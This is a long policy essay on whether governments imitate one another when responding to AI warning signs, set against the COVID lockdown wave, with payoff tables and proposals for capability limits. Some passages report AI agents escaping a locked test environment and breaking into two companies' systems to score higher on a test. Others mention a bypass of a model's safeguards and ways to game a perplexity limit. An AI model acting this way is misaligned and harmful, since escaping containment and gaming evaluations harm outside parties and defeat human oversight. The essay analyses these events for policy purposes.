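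Governments can coordinate by sharing a rule for when to close, without all closing on the same day. Karatayev, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown*, simulated school and workplace closures in the Canadian province of Ontario. They compared closing and reopening the whole province together with closing each county when its own confirmed cases passed a threshold that applied to every county. With well-chosen thresholds, the county-by-county approach needed 22% fewer person-days of closure for a similar number of infections. When counties set their own thresholds, both infections and days of closure rose, because counties that reopened too soon exported cases to their neighbours.

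Such a rule would have been hard to apply in March 2020. The simulation began with 75 days of closure across the whole province. Karatayev and colleagues found that counties could safely skip this stage only if they tested widely and closed after detecting just a few cases, and Ontario probably did not test enough for that. Many national governments were in the same position. Because they lacked enough tests to know when they had crossed a shared threshold, closing at about the same time may have been safer than each waiting for its own case count to rise, even though some closed too early as a result.

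## How far governments have followed one another on AI

Since 2023 several governments have restricted an AI product or set up an AI agency soon after another government did the same. Each case involves too few countries for a hazard model, so imitation can only be judged by the order in which governments acted, the reasons they gave, and whether the same news would have prompted each of them to act anyway.

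### Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy became the first Western country to restrict ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on such data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April after making changes.

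No other EU regulator copied Italy's block of ChatGPT, though they enforced the same data protection law and Italy had shown that a block was feasible. Spain and Canada opened inquiries, and the EU's data protection authorities formed a joint task force within two weeks. Regulators had time to investigate first because the harm was not doubling every few days, as infections can in an outbreak.

The Garante acted again on 30 January 2025, this time against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days of its launch. According to the Garante's announcement (2025), the companies behind it said when questioned that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante barred them from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

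More governments acted on DeepSeek than on ChatGPT. Taiwan told its agencies not to use it the day after Italy acted, Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February, and South Korea suspended new downloads from 15 February until late April. These governments acted soon after Italy, but their reasons mostly don't suggest that they were following it. Taiwan and Australia cited national security and restricted only official use. Both were already wary of Chinese technology, and Australia had banned TikTok from the same devices in 2023. The US Navy had warned its personnel against DeepSeek before Italy acted. Only South Korea's measure closely resembled Italy's, because in both countries a privacy regulator objected to the company's handling of personal data and limited the public's access.

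A common alarm explains most of this sequence. DeepSeek became popular in many countries in the same week, so their governments all had to decide how to respond at the same time. Those with a policy on Chinese apps could apply it, just as governments had been able to draw on national pandemic plans that provided for school closures. The United States has also stopped short of a general ban. As of October 2026, it was limiting Chinese models partly through rules on government purchasing, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

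The Grok case looks more like imitation. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, as Berry (2026) reports in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. The Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after receiving promises of better safeguards.

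Malaysia acted one day after Indonesia, too soon to have learned anything from Indonesia's results. Malaysia's regulator had already sent formal notices to Musk's companies that month, so it was preparing its own case. Governments from Europe to Asia had also condemned Grok's sexualized images or opened inquiries before Indonesia acted, according to a Reuters report in VnExpress, *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Experts quoted in Ang's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (2026) thought government action had probably been inevitable.

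The first three blocks came in Southeast Asia, while Britain's regulator, faced with the same images, opened an investigation. Alarm alone does not explain this difference. Imitation among neighbours could explain it, but so could their laws, because Indonesia and Malaysia both ban online pornography and often block websites that carry it. Indonesia's decision may have influenced when Malaysia acted more than whether it acted.

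### AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in the week of the first international AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Japan and Singapore set up their own within months, and Canada and South Korea did so by the end of 2024. An international network of these institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU and Kenya.

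The spread of AI safety institutes is the best evidence that governments have imitated one another on AI. Worry about the newest models could have persuaded many governments to act in 2024, but it would not have led them all to choose the same kind of agency with nearly the same name. They also chose it before the first institutes had shown whether testing made anyone safer, so they were not learning from results. Some of the spread was coordination rather than imitation, because governments discussed the institutes at summits and agreed to work through them.

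Both founders later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The United States was not necessarily following Britain. The Trump administration had opposed heavy regulation since taking office in January, and Britain made its change three days after the US vice-president criticised such regulation at a summit in Paris. If either government influenced the other, the United States more likely influenced Britain.

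Governments can copy a testing institute more easily than they can get access to the models it would test. Testing in the United States is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for it since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Britain also relies on these companies' consent. For a time in 2026 it needed Washington's as well, because the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release. The administration dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A parliamentary committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of any legal power to obtain models among the gaps in British regulation.

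### Financial regulators and Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It shared the model with only about 40 other companies so they could start fixing their systems. That week the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of the largest American banks. The Bank of Canada met Canadian banks that Friday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, and the Bank of England arranged its own briefings. The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026) reports that by 20 April Australia's markets regulator was monitoring the model "along with peer regulators".

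These reactions spread as quickly as school closures did in March 2020, and shared alarm is enough to explain them. The announcement reached every regulator on the same day, and banks everywhere use the software in question. Many of the officials then attended the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington, where Mythos dominated the discussions.

But the regulators did not all have the same evidence. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) describes European regulators who felt uninformed because most had not been able to test the model. Some American authorities were believed to have access to it. A European regulator could therefore reasonably treat the urgent meeting in Washington as a sign that people with better information were worried. This is how an informational cascade begins,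 though here copying committed a regulator to little more than holding a meeting.

The same officials were much more cautious about binding rules. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that no governance framework existed for such models. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators may miss the target and distort the technology's development if they set rules too early, and may find things out of control if they act too late. Ministers faced much the same choice over when to close schools, but had to make it within days.

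### The American export controls of June 2026

Two months later, on 12 June, the US government went much further. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, this was the first time export controls had been enforced to control access to an AI model.

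The order gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique expose only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Late in June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. A week later, according to Reuters, Mythos was still open only to some trusted American organisations.

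Other governments saw a better-informed government make a drastic decision but did not see the evidence behind it. Under the cascade model, they should have copied it, but most treated the shutdown as a warning about the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The European Commission said it was assessing the practical effects and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes similar reactions from politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany. None of them proposed restricting a model.

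Even the plans for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control, were mostly not a response to the shutdown. The Commission had published its package on 3 June, and Canada had launched a $2.3 billion strategy on 4 June, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The shutdown gave both governments a better argument for their existing plans.

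Governments may have had no reason to copy the order, whatever they thought of it. When the United States acted against Fable and Mythos, the models went off in France too, so a French ban would have changed nothing, whereas French schools stayed open after Italy closed its own, until France closed them. Britain also had some evidence of its own, because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. And the order's purpose was unclear. *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis published by IAPP, argues that it was probably a disputed safety measure, and that it singled out foreigners only because export control was the legal tool available. A government that saw it as an attempt to keep the best models for Americans would have learned little from it about the danger.

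The order had more influence on American companies. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. Foreign governments would find the system hard to imitate even if they wanted to, because the administration has not published the framework behind it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

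### China's controls on AI exports

China is the government most likely to have followed the United States on AI. In early July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month talking to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote that month that such a move would mirror Washington's. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

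The dates leave room for some American influence, but China was already moving in this direction. In April its state planner ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China. In May a group of Chinese legal experts suggested keeping the most sensitive models within the country, and new rules on overseas deals followed in early June. All three steps came before the American order. They are described in the Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

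China does not mention the United States in its official reasons for the draft export controls. Its commerce ministry called the draft routine and not directed at any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. But two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. That alarm about a rival's capabilities could have led China to protect its own technology even if the Commerce Department had left Anthropic alone.

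The two governments also restricted different things. The American order stopped foreigners from using the models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the Chinese draft would control the transfer of the technology but leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. By 22 October two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration needed to license their models abroad. China may have taken the idea of treating an AI model as a strategic export from the United States, but it did not copy the American measure.

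### Competition as a reason not to regulate

Competition does little to explain the lockdowns, but governments regularly cite it when they weaken or postpone AI rules. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports because the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, citing competitiveness and the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. In spring 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reporting of advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

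These decisions are not clear cases of one government copying another's retreat. The Commission had its own problem with the standards, and Trump was worried about a rival's progress, not its regulations. The order he eventually signed on 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later his administration took Anthropic's models off the market. For three weeks, at least, alarm about security outweighed the fear of losing ground to China.

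The British government has given a different reason for not acting alone. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. He said that American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of these models, so a British law could cut the country off from the newest ones (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026). Whitty was also reluctant for Britain to move first in March 2020, but unlike Reynolds he could expect other countries to act within days.

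On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of AI systems before release, citing recent cases of such systems escaping safety tests and breaking into real systems. They signed a joint statement, which is evidence of coordination and shared alarm rather than of governments copying one another. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, and South Korea has passed a law with some similar duties, but signing a statement commits a government to much less than either law.

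### Which measures have spread

The measures that spread were mostly ones that governments could take quickly, using powers they already had, and without giving up anything they badly wanted.

| Measure | First to act | Who acted later | What acting required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on ChatGPT | Italy, March 2023 | No other regulator under the same law | Ordering a popular product to comply with data protection law |
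| AI safety institute | Britain and the US, November 2023 | Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others | A budget and the cooperation of AI companies |
| Limits on DeepSeek | US Navy and Italy, January 2025 | Taiwan, Australia, South Korea | In most cases, an instruction to officials |
| Block on Grok | Indonesia, January 2026 | Malaysia, the Philippines | An existing power to block websites |
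| Talks with banks about Mythos | US, April 2026 | Canada, Britain | A meeting |
| Withdrawal of an advanced model | US, June 2026 | Nobody | Authority over the developer |
| Export controls covering AI models | US, June 2026 | China, in a draft of October 2026 | Technology that other countries want |

Difficulty does not fully explain whether governments follow one another, since blocking ChatGPT would have been no harder for Spain than for Italy. The sample is also small and probably biased, because journalists write about the second country to block a chatbot more often than about the many that considered a block and decided against it.

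One obstacle to copying the strictest measures is physical. Every government had schools to close in March 2020, so the number that did so could rise from a handful to more than 150. By contrast, only the few governments with a leading AI developer in their territory can withdraw an advanced model at its source, however alarmed the rest become. Other governments can block a service at home, as Indonesia did, but people abroad can still use the model to attack computers in their countries.

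## What the lockdown wave implies for responses to AI warning signs

Many governments that had hesitated through February 2020 locked down within about two weeks of one another in March. Someone who hopes for an equally quick response to AI could argue that governments acted in 2020 once their peers had, and that they will look to each other again because an AI warning sign will leave them just as uncertain. A warning sign here is an incident, test result or disclosure that suggests AI systems may cause severe harm. If the analogy holds, a few governments that act early could set off a wide response. The argument also assumes that a government can do something useful about AI on its own, as nearly every government could about the virus.

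### Krakovna's comparison and its critics

Krakovna (2020), an AI safety researcher, drew a gloomier lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years instead of suddenly. She used a definition in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff should give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that governments had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them.

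Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Playing down the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which seemed like panic. Krakovna expected the same to happen with AI.

Wuhan locked down nearly seven weeks before Italy did nationally, and no Western government followed it in that time. The hopeful analogy leaves out those wasted weeks. If an early mover were enough to start a wave, this one should have started in January. Governments may have needed an early mover they considered similar to themselves, or they may have needed to be frightened first. It is still unclear how much of the March rush was imitation and how much was alarm about the virus itself, so the claim that governments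 acted because their peers did is only partly established.

Critics of the comparison with AI point out that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was slow for a virus but would be fast for AI if takeoff lasts years. Developers can also choose not to build a dangerous system, whereas nobody can prevent every new virus. But a gradual build-up of AI incidents might never create the sense of crisis that made governments decide so quickly in March 2020.

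Krakovna later added evidence from the virus's variants. Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Britain and Canada banned some travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home, although experts knew by then that such bans would not work. But Krakovna believed governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an earlier one.

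### Whether a warning shot would be enough

Some researchers hope for a "warning shot", an AI incident bad enough to persuade governments but limited enough to leave them time to act. Krakovna's notes give a reason to doubt that this would work. Because the virus may have escaped from a laboratory, the pandemic was a warning about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. She knew of no significant new effort to ban such research. The US government restricted its funding of it in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

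Governments responded to COVID-19 within weeks but took years to act on one of its possible causes, if they acted at all. They could likewise respond faster to an AI incident than to its causes. If an AI system broke into a hospital network, governments would probably move fast to secure other hospitals. Restricting the development of such systems would take longer, because people would disagree about whether the system, its user or the hospital's old software was to blame.

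The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 29 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

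This incident was alarming but did limited damage, so it looks like the kind that advocates of warning shots had in mind. It seems to have affected the people who build AI more than the American president. In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

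### Why AI warnings are harder to read

AI warnings will be uncertain in a different way from COVID-19. In March 2020 nobody knew how many people had the virus, but deaths were a clear unit that officials could count daily and compare between countries. When the toll was doubling every few days, they could also roughly forecast the next week's. There is no such unit for the OpenAI incident. Two break-ins in July do not imply four in August, and experts can disagree about whether an agent that cheats on a test is a step towards something much worse.

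This difference could make copying for information stronger with AI than it was with COVID-19, because a government that can't interpret the evidence has more reason to rely on others' judgement. Copying to avoid blame should be weaker. Ministers who kept schools open in 2020 faced a daily death toll that journalists compared with the tolls in neighbouring countries, but ministers who decline to restrict AI face no such comparison unless the harm has already happened.

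Governments would also find it harder to tell whether a restriction on AI had worked than whether a lockdown had. Infections fall within weeks of an effective lockdown. If no disaster follows a limit on AI, the limit may have prevented one, or the danger may have been exaggerated. Governments could therefore go on copying a bad limit for longer.

With AI, it is also less obvious what to copy. Everyone understood what closing a school meant, and lockdown measures all aimed to reduce contact between people. "Slowing down AI" can mean many things. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes both halting whole categories of work until researchers can be confident that they are safe and introducing safety requirements that slow progress only as a side effect.

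The people closest to the technology agree more on the need for rules than on what the rules should be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced models, with similar proposals. In early August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described a clash over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. A government that wanted to follow its peers could find some spreading it and others containing it.

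### Two payoff tables

The analogy is weakest on whether a government can act usefully alone. A simple model of two countries with growing outbreaks, using invented numbers, shows why. A lockdown does 4 units of harm to the country that imposes it, but prevents 6 units of harm there and, by reducing infections across the border, 1 unit in the other country. The table gives each country's net gain compared with neither locking down.

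| | B locks down | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A locks down | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 2, B gains 1 |
| A stays open | A gains 1, B gains 2 | 0 for both |

If country B locks down, country A gains 3 by doing the same and 1 by staying open. If B stays open, A gains 2 by locking down and nothing by staying open. A should therefore lock down whatever B does. This holds only when a lockdown does a country more good than harm, which was more likely in Italy than in countries where the virus had hardly arrived.

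Now suppose two countries each have a leading AI developer. If neither limits development, each expects 10 units of harm from a dangerous system. If only one does, the expected harm falls only to 9, because the other country may still build the system and its effects would cross borders. If both do, it falls to 2. A country that limits development loses 3 units of benefits. If it does so alone, it loses 2 more as its rival pulls ahead, and the rival gains those 2.

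| | B limits AI development | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A limits AI development | A gains 5, B gains 5 | A loses 4, B gains 3 |
| A does not | A gains 3, B loses 4 | 0 for both |

A's best choice now depends on B's. If B adopts a limit, A gains 5 by joining and only 3 by carrying on. If B does not, A loses 4 by acting alone. Each country does best by matching the other, which sounds ideal for imitation, but matching can just as well leave both without a limit. If A thinks B will adopt a limit with probability p, A should adopt one only if

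5p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 3p

which means that p must be at least 2/3. In the lockdown table, A should act even if p is zero.

Companies already face the danger of acting alone. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause would have put OpenAI at little competitive disadvantage if every competitor had paused too.

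The situation gets worse if pulling ahead is worth 5 to the rival instead of 2. If B adopts a limit, A gains 6 by carrying on and 5 by joining. Each country does better without a limit whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing when they could each have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the AI companies in July. Imitation cannot solve it, because each country would welcome the other's limit but not copy it. An agreement would need a penalty of more than 1 unit for breaking it.

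A government therefore has little to gain by pulling ahead if it fears losing control of its own systems, but a lot to gain if it mainly fears its rival's. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that keeping American companies in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits, describes countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

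Each country that locked down in 2020 reduced infections on its own territory, so even a wave among small countries was useful. But if a hundred countries with no leading AI developer banned training very capable models, the expected harm would barely change. A few smaller countries have influence because of what they supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print them. These countries could help enforce a limit, but they could hardly replace American and Chinese participation.

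But many protective measures belong in the first table. A country that repairs vulnerable software or prepares its banks for AI-assisted attacks is safer even if no other country does the same. A few early movers could plausibly set off a wave of such measures. Altman suggested something like this when he said that developers might have to go more slowly to give society time to "harden". The lockdown wave is a better precedent for such preparation than for restrictions on AI development.

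### A trusted body that raises the alarm

Governments that do not want to act first could wait for a signal from an organisation they all trust. The WHO had that role in 2020, although it is unclear how much its pandemic declaration added to governments' existing alarm. No organisation has the same standing on AI. To earn it, an organisation would need access to evidence that companies and governments now keep to themselves. It would also need to have no stake in which country leads in AI, because the leading country will suspect a trick if a country that is behind announces that development has become too dangerous.

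The United States and China took a small step towards sharing warnings at a summit in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Both governments described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

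The channel between the United States and China could spread an alarm quickly between the two governments that matter most, but it would do less for everyone else. Canada or Indonesia would have nothing to act on unless one of the two did something visible. Even then, they would see only the decision and not the evidence behind it, which is the situation that produces informational cascades. An alarm body would help more if it published its evidence, so that governments could judge it for themselves instead of counting how many others had reacted.

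The talks have not yet produced a limit on AI development. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not require either country to build less capable systems. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

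### Thresholds agreed in advance

Governments or companies can also agree beforehand how to respond if AI systems reach a certain level. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and points out that they suit people with very different expectations. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are decades away gives up little by promising to stop when they appear. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models.

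Under a shared threshold, each developer would stop when its own systems reached it, as counties did in the Ontario simulation, instead of all developers stopping on the same date. This approach would depend on good tests, as the Ontario scheme did.

Those tests are running out. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it cannot do certain dangerous things, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains. A test can show this only if the model fails it. Once models pass every available test, nobody can tell how far above the threshold they are. The article suggests giving models problems that nobody has solved, but it would be difficult to set a threshold in advance using such problems, since people don't know how hard they are.

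In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, perplexity. AI developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity is a score of how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or word fragments in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If it improves to 1/6, its perplexity falls to 6. The part in brackets is called the loss, and it falls along with perplexity. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that no developer's model may go below.

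Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their post of 30 November. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin points out, they do not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

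Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) gave Anthropic's own loss figures, and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid a process in which AI systems build ever better successors without human oversight. But he thought loss worked better as a research tool than as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because they learn to write code and solve scientific problems largely in a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. A limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Companies could also game the limit easily, for example by excluding from the training data the kind of text inspectors use to measure loss.

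In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast progress would continue under such a limit. He studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers the models learn in training. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, progress that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years under a limit (1.3 to 2.9 years across the interval). The real delay could be shorter, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies.

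Perplexity still has an advantage over the usual alternative, a limit on the computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit becomes weaker every year. Perplexity reflects these improvements, at least for pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR, a group that tests AI models, making this point. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Developers in the United States and China would have even more reason to hide such figures from each other.

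### Commitments conditional on others

A developer or government that fears acting alone can promise to adopt a limit only if others do. Such a promise changes the second payoff table more than an early mover's example can, because a country whose promise takes effect only when its rival's does cannot end up acting alone and losing 4.

Suppose five leading developers have adoption thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the last will adopt a limit only if all four others do. If they only watch one another, none will adopt the limit, because none is willing to go first. If each instead publishes its threshold as a binding promise, the limit takes effect for all five at once, because four others adopting is enough to meet every threshold.

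A single refusal can undo such an arrangement. If one of the two developers with a threshold of 1 refuses to take part, the remaining four have only three others each to count on, so the developer with a threshold of 4 drops out. That leaves three developers with two others each, so the one with a threshold of 3 drops out, then the one with a threshold of 2, and finally the last. If the developer with the threshold of 4 had refused instead, the other four would have stayed.

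The November proposal is only partly conditional. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki suggested that each company could adopt common limits on its own. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Pachocki and Kaplan both work for American companies. If only American companies kept to a limit, the United States would be in the position of the country that loses 4.

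Conditional promises also require each side to know whether the other is keeping them. Anyone could see in 2020 whether a country's schools were open, but a company can train a model in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the number of calculations used to train a model and verify the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. The proposal includes so much verification because it is designed for parties that don't trust each other.

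Its authors thought the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that better AI or new development methods could weaken it. The plan also needs far more political agreement than the November talks produced. Each government could start more modestly by letting the other's experts check a single claim, such as how much computing went into one model. If that raised each side's confidence in the other from one in two to more than two in three, a limit would become worthwhile in the example above.

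### What could go wrong if governments follow one another

Governments that copy each other can all make the same mistake. With AI, they would also have fewer sources of evidence than in 2020, mainly a handful of companies and testing institutes. If they all relied on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, they would all miss any dangerous ability it failed to reveal. They would also be less likely to discover the mistake, because if both countries with leading developers adopted the same limit, there would be no comparable country without it.

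Copying also favours measures that are easy to announce. The Omicron travel bans were one example, since a government can stop flights overnight and the public can see it happen. The AI measures that have spread so far, such as new testing institutes and blocks on individual chatbots, were also fairly easy to adopt. They may be worthwhile, but a government that copies them from its peers may feel that it has dealt with the warning while the AI development that caused it continues elsewhere.

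Restrictions can also outlast the reason for them if governments copy each other's tightening but not each other's relaxing, as they seem to have done with COVID-19 rules. An AI limit could persist if the agency enforcing it would lose funding without it, or if ministers fear blame for lifting it. Altman and Brockman's proposal addresses this in principle, because its limits would loosen as safety methods improve. But the developers who would have to show that their safeguards are adequate would also profit from looser limits, so someone else would need to judge the evidence.

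Italy's lockdown decree of March 2020 was set to expire in less than four weeks unless the government renewed it. An expiry date would also force governments to reconsider a limit on AI, but it carries more risk than it did for a lockdown, because a government that reopens schools too early can close them again, whereas if a limit lapses too early and a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, governments cannot recall the copies.
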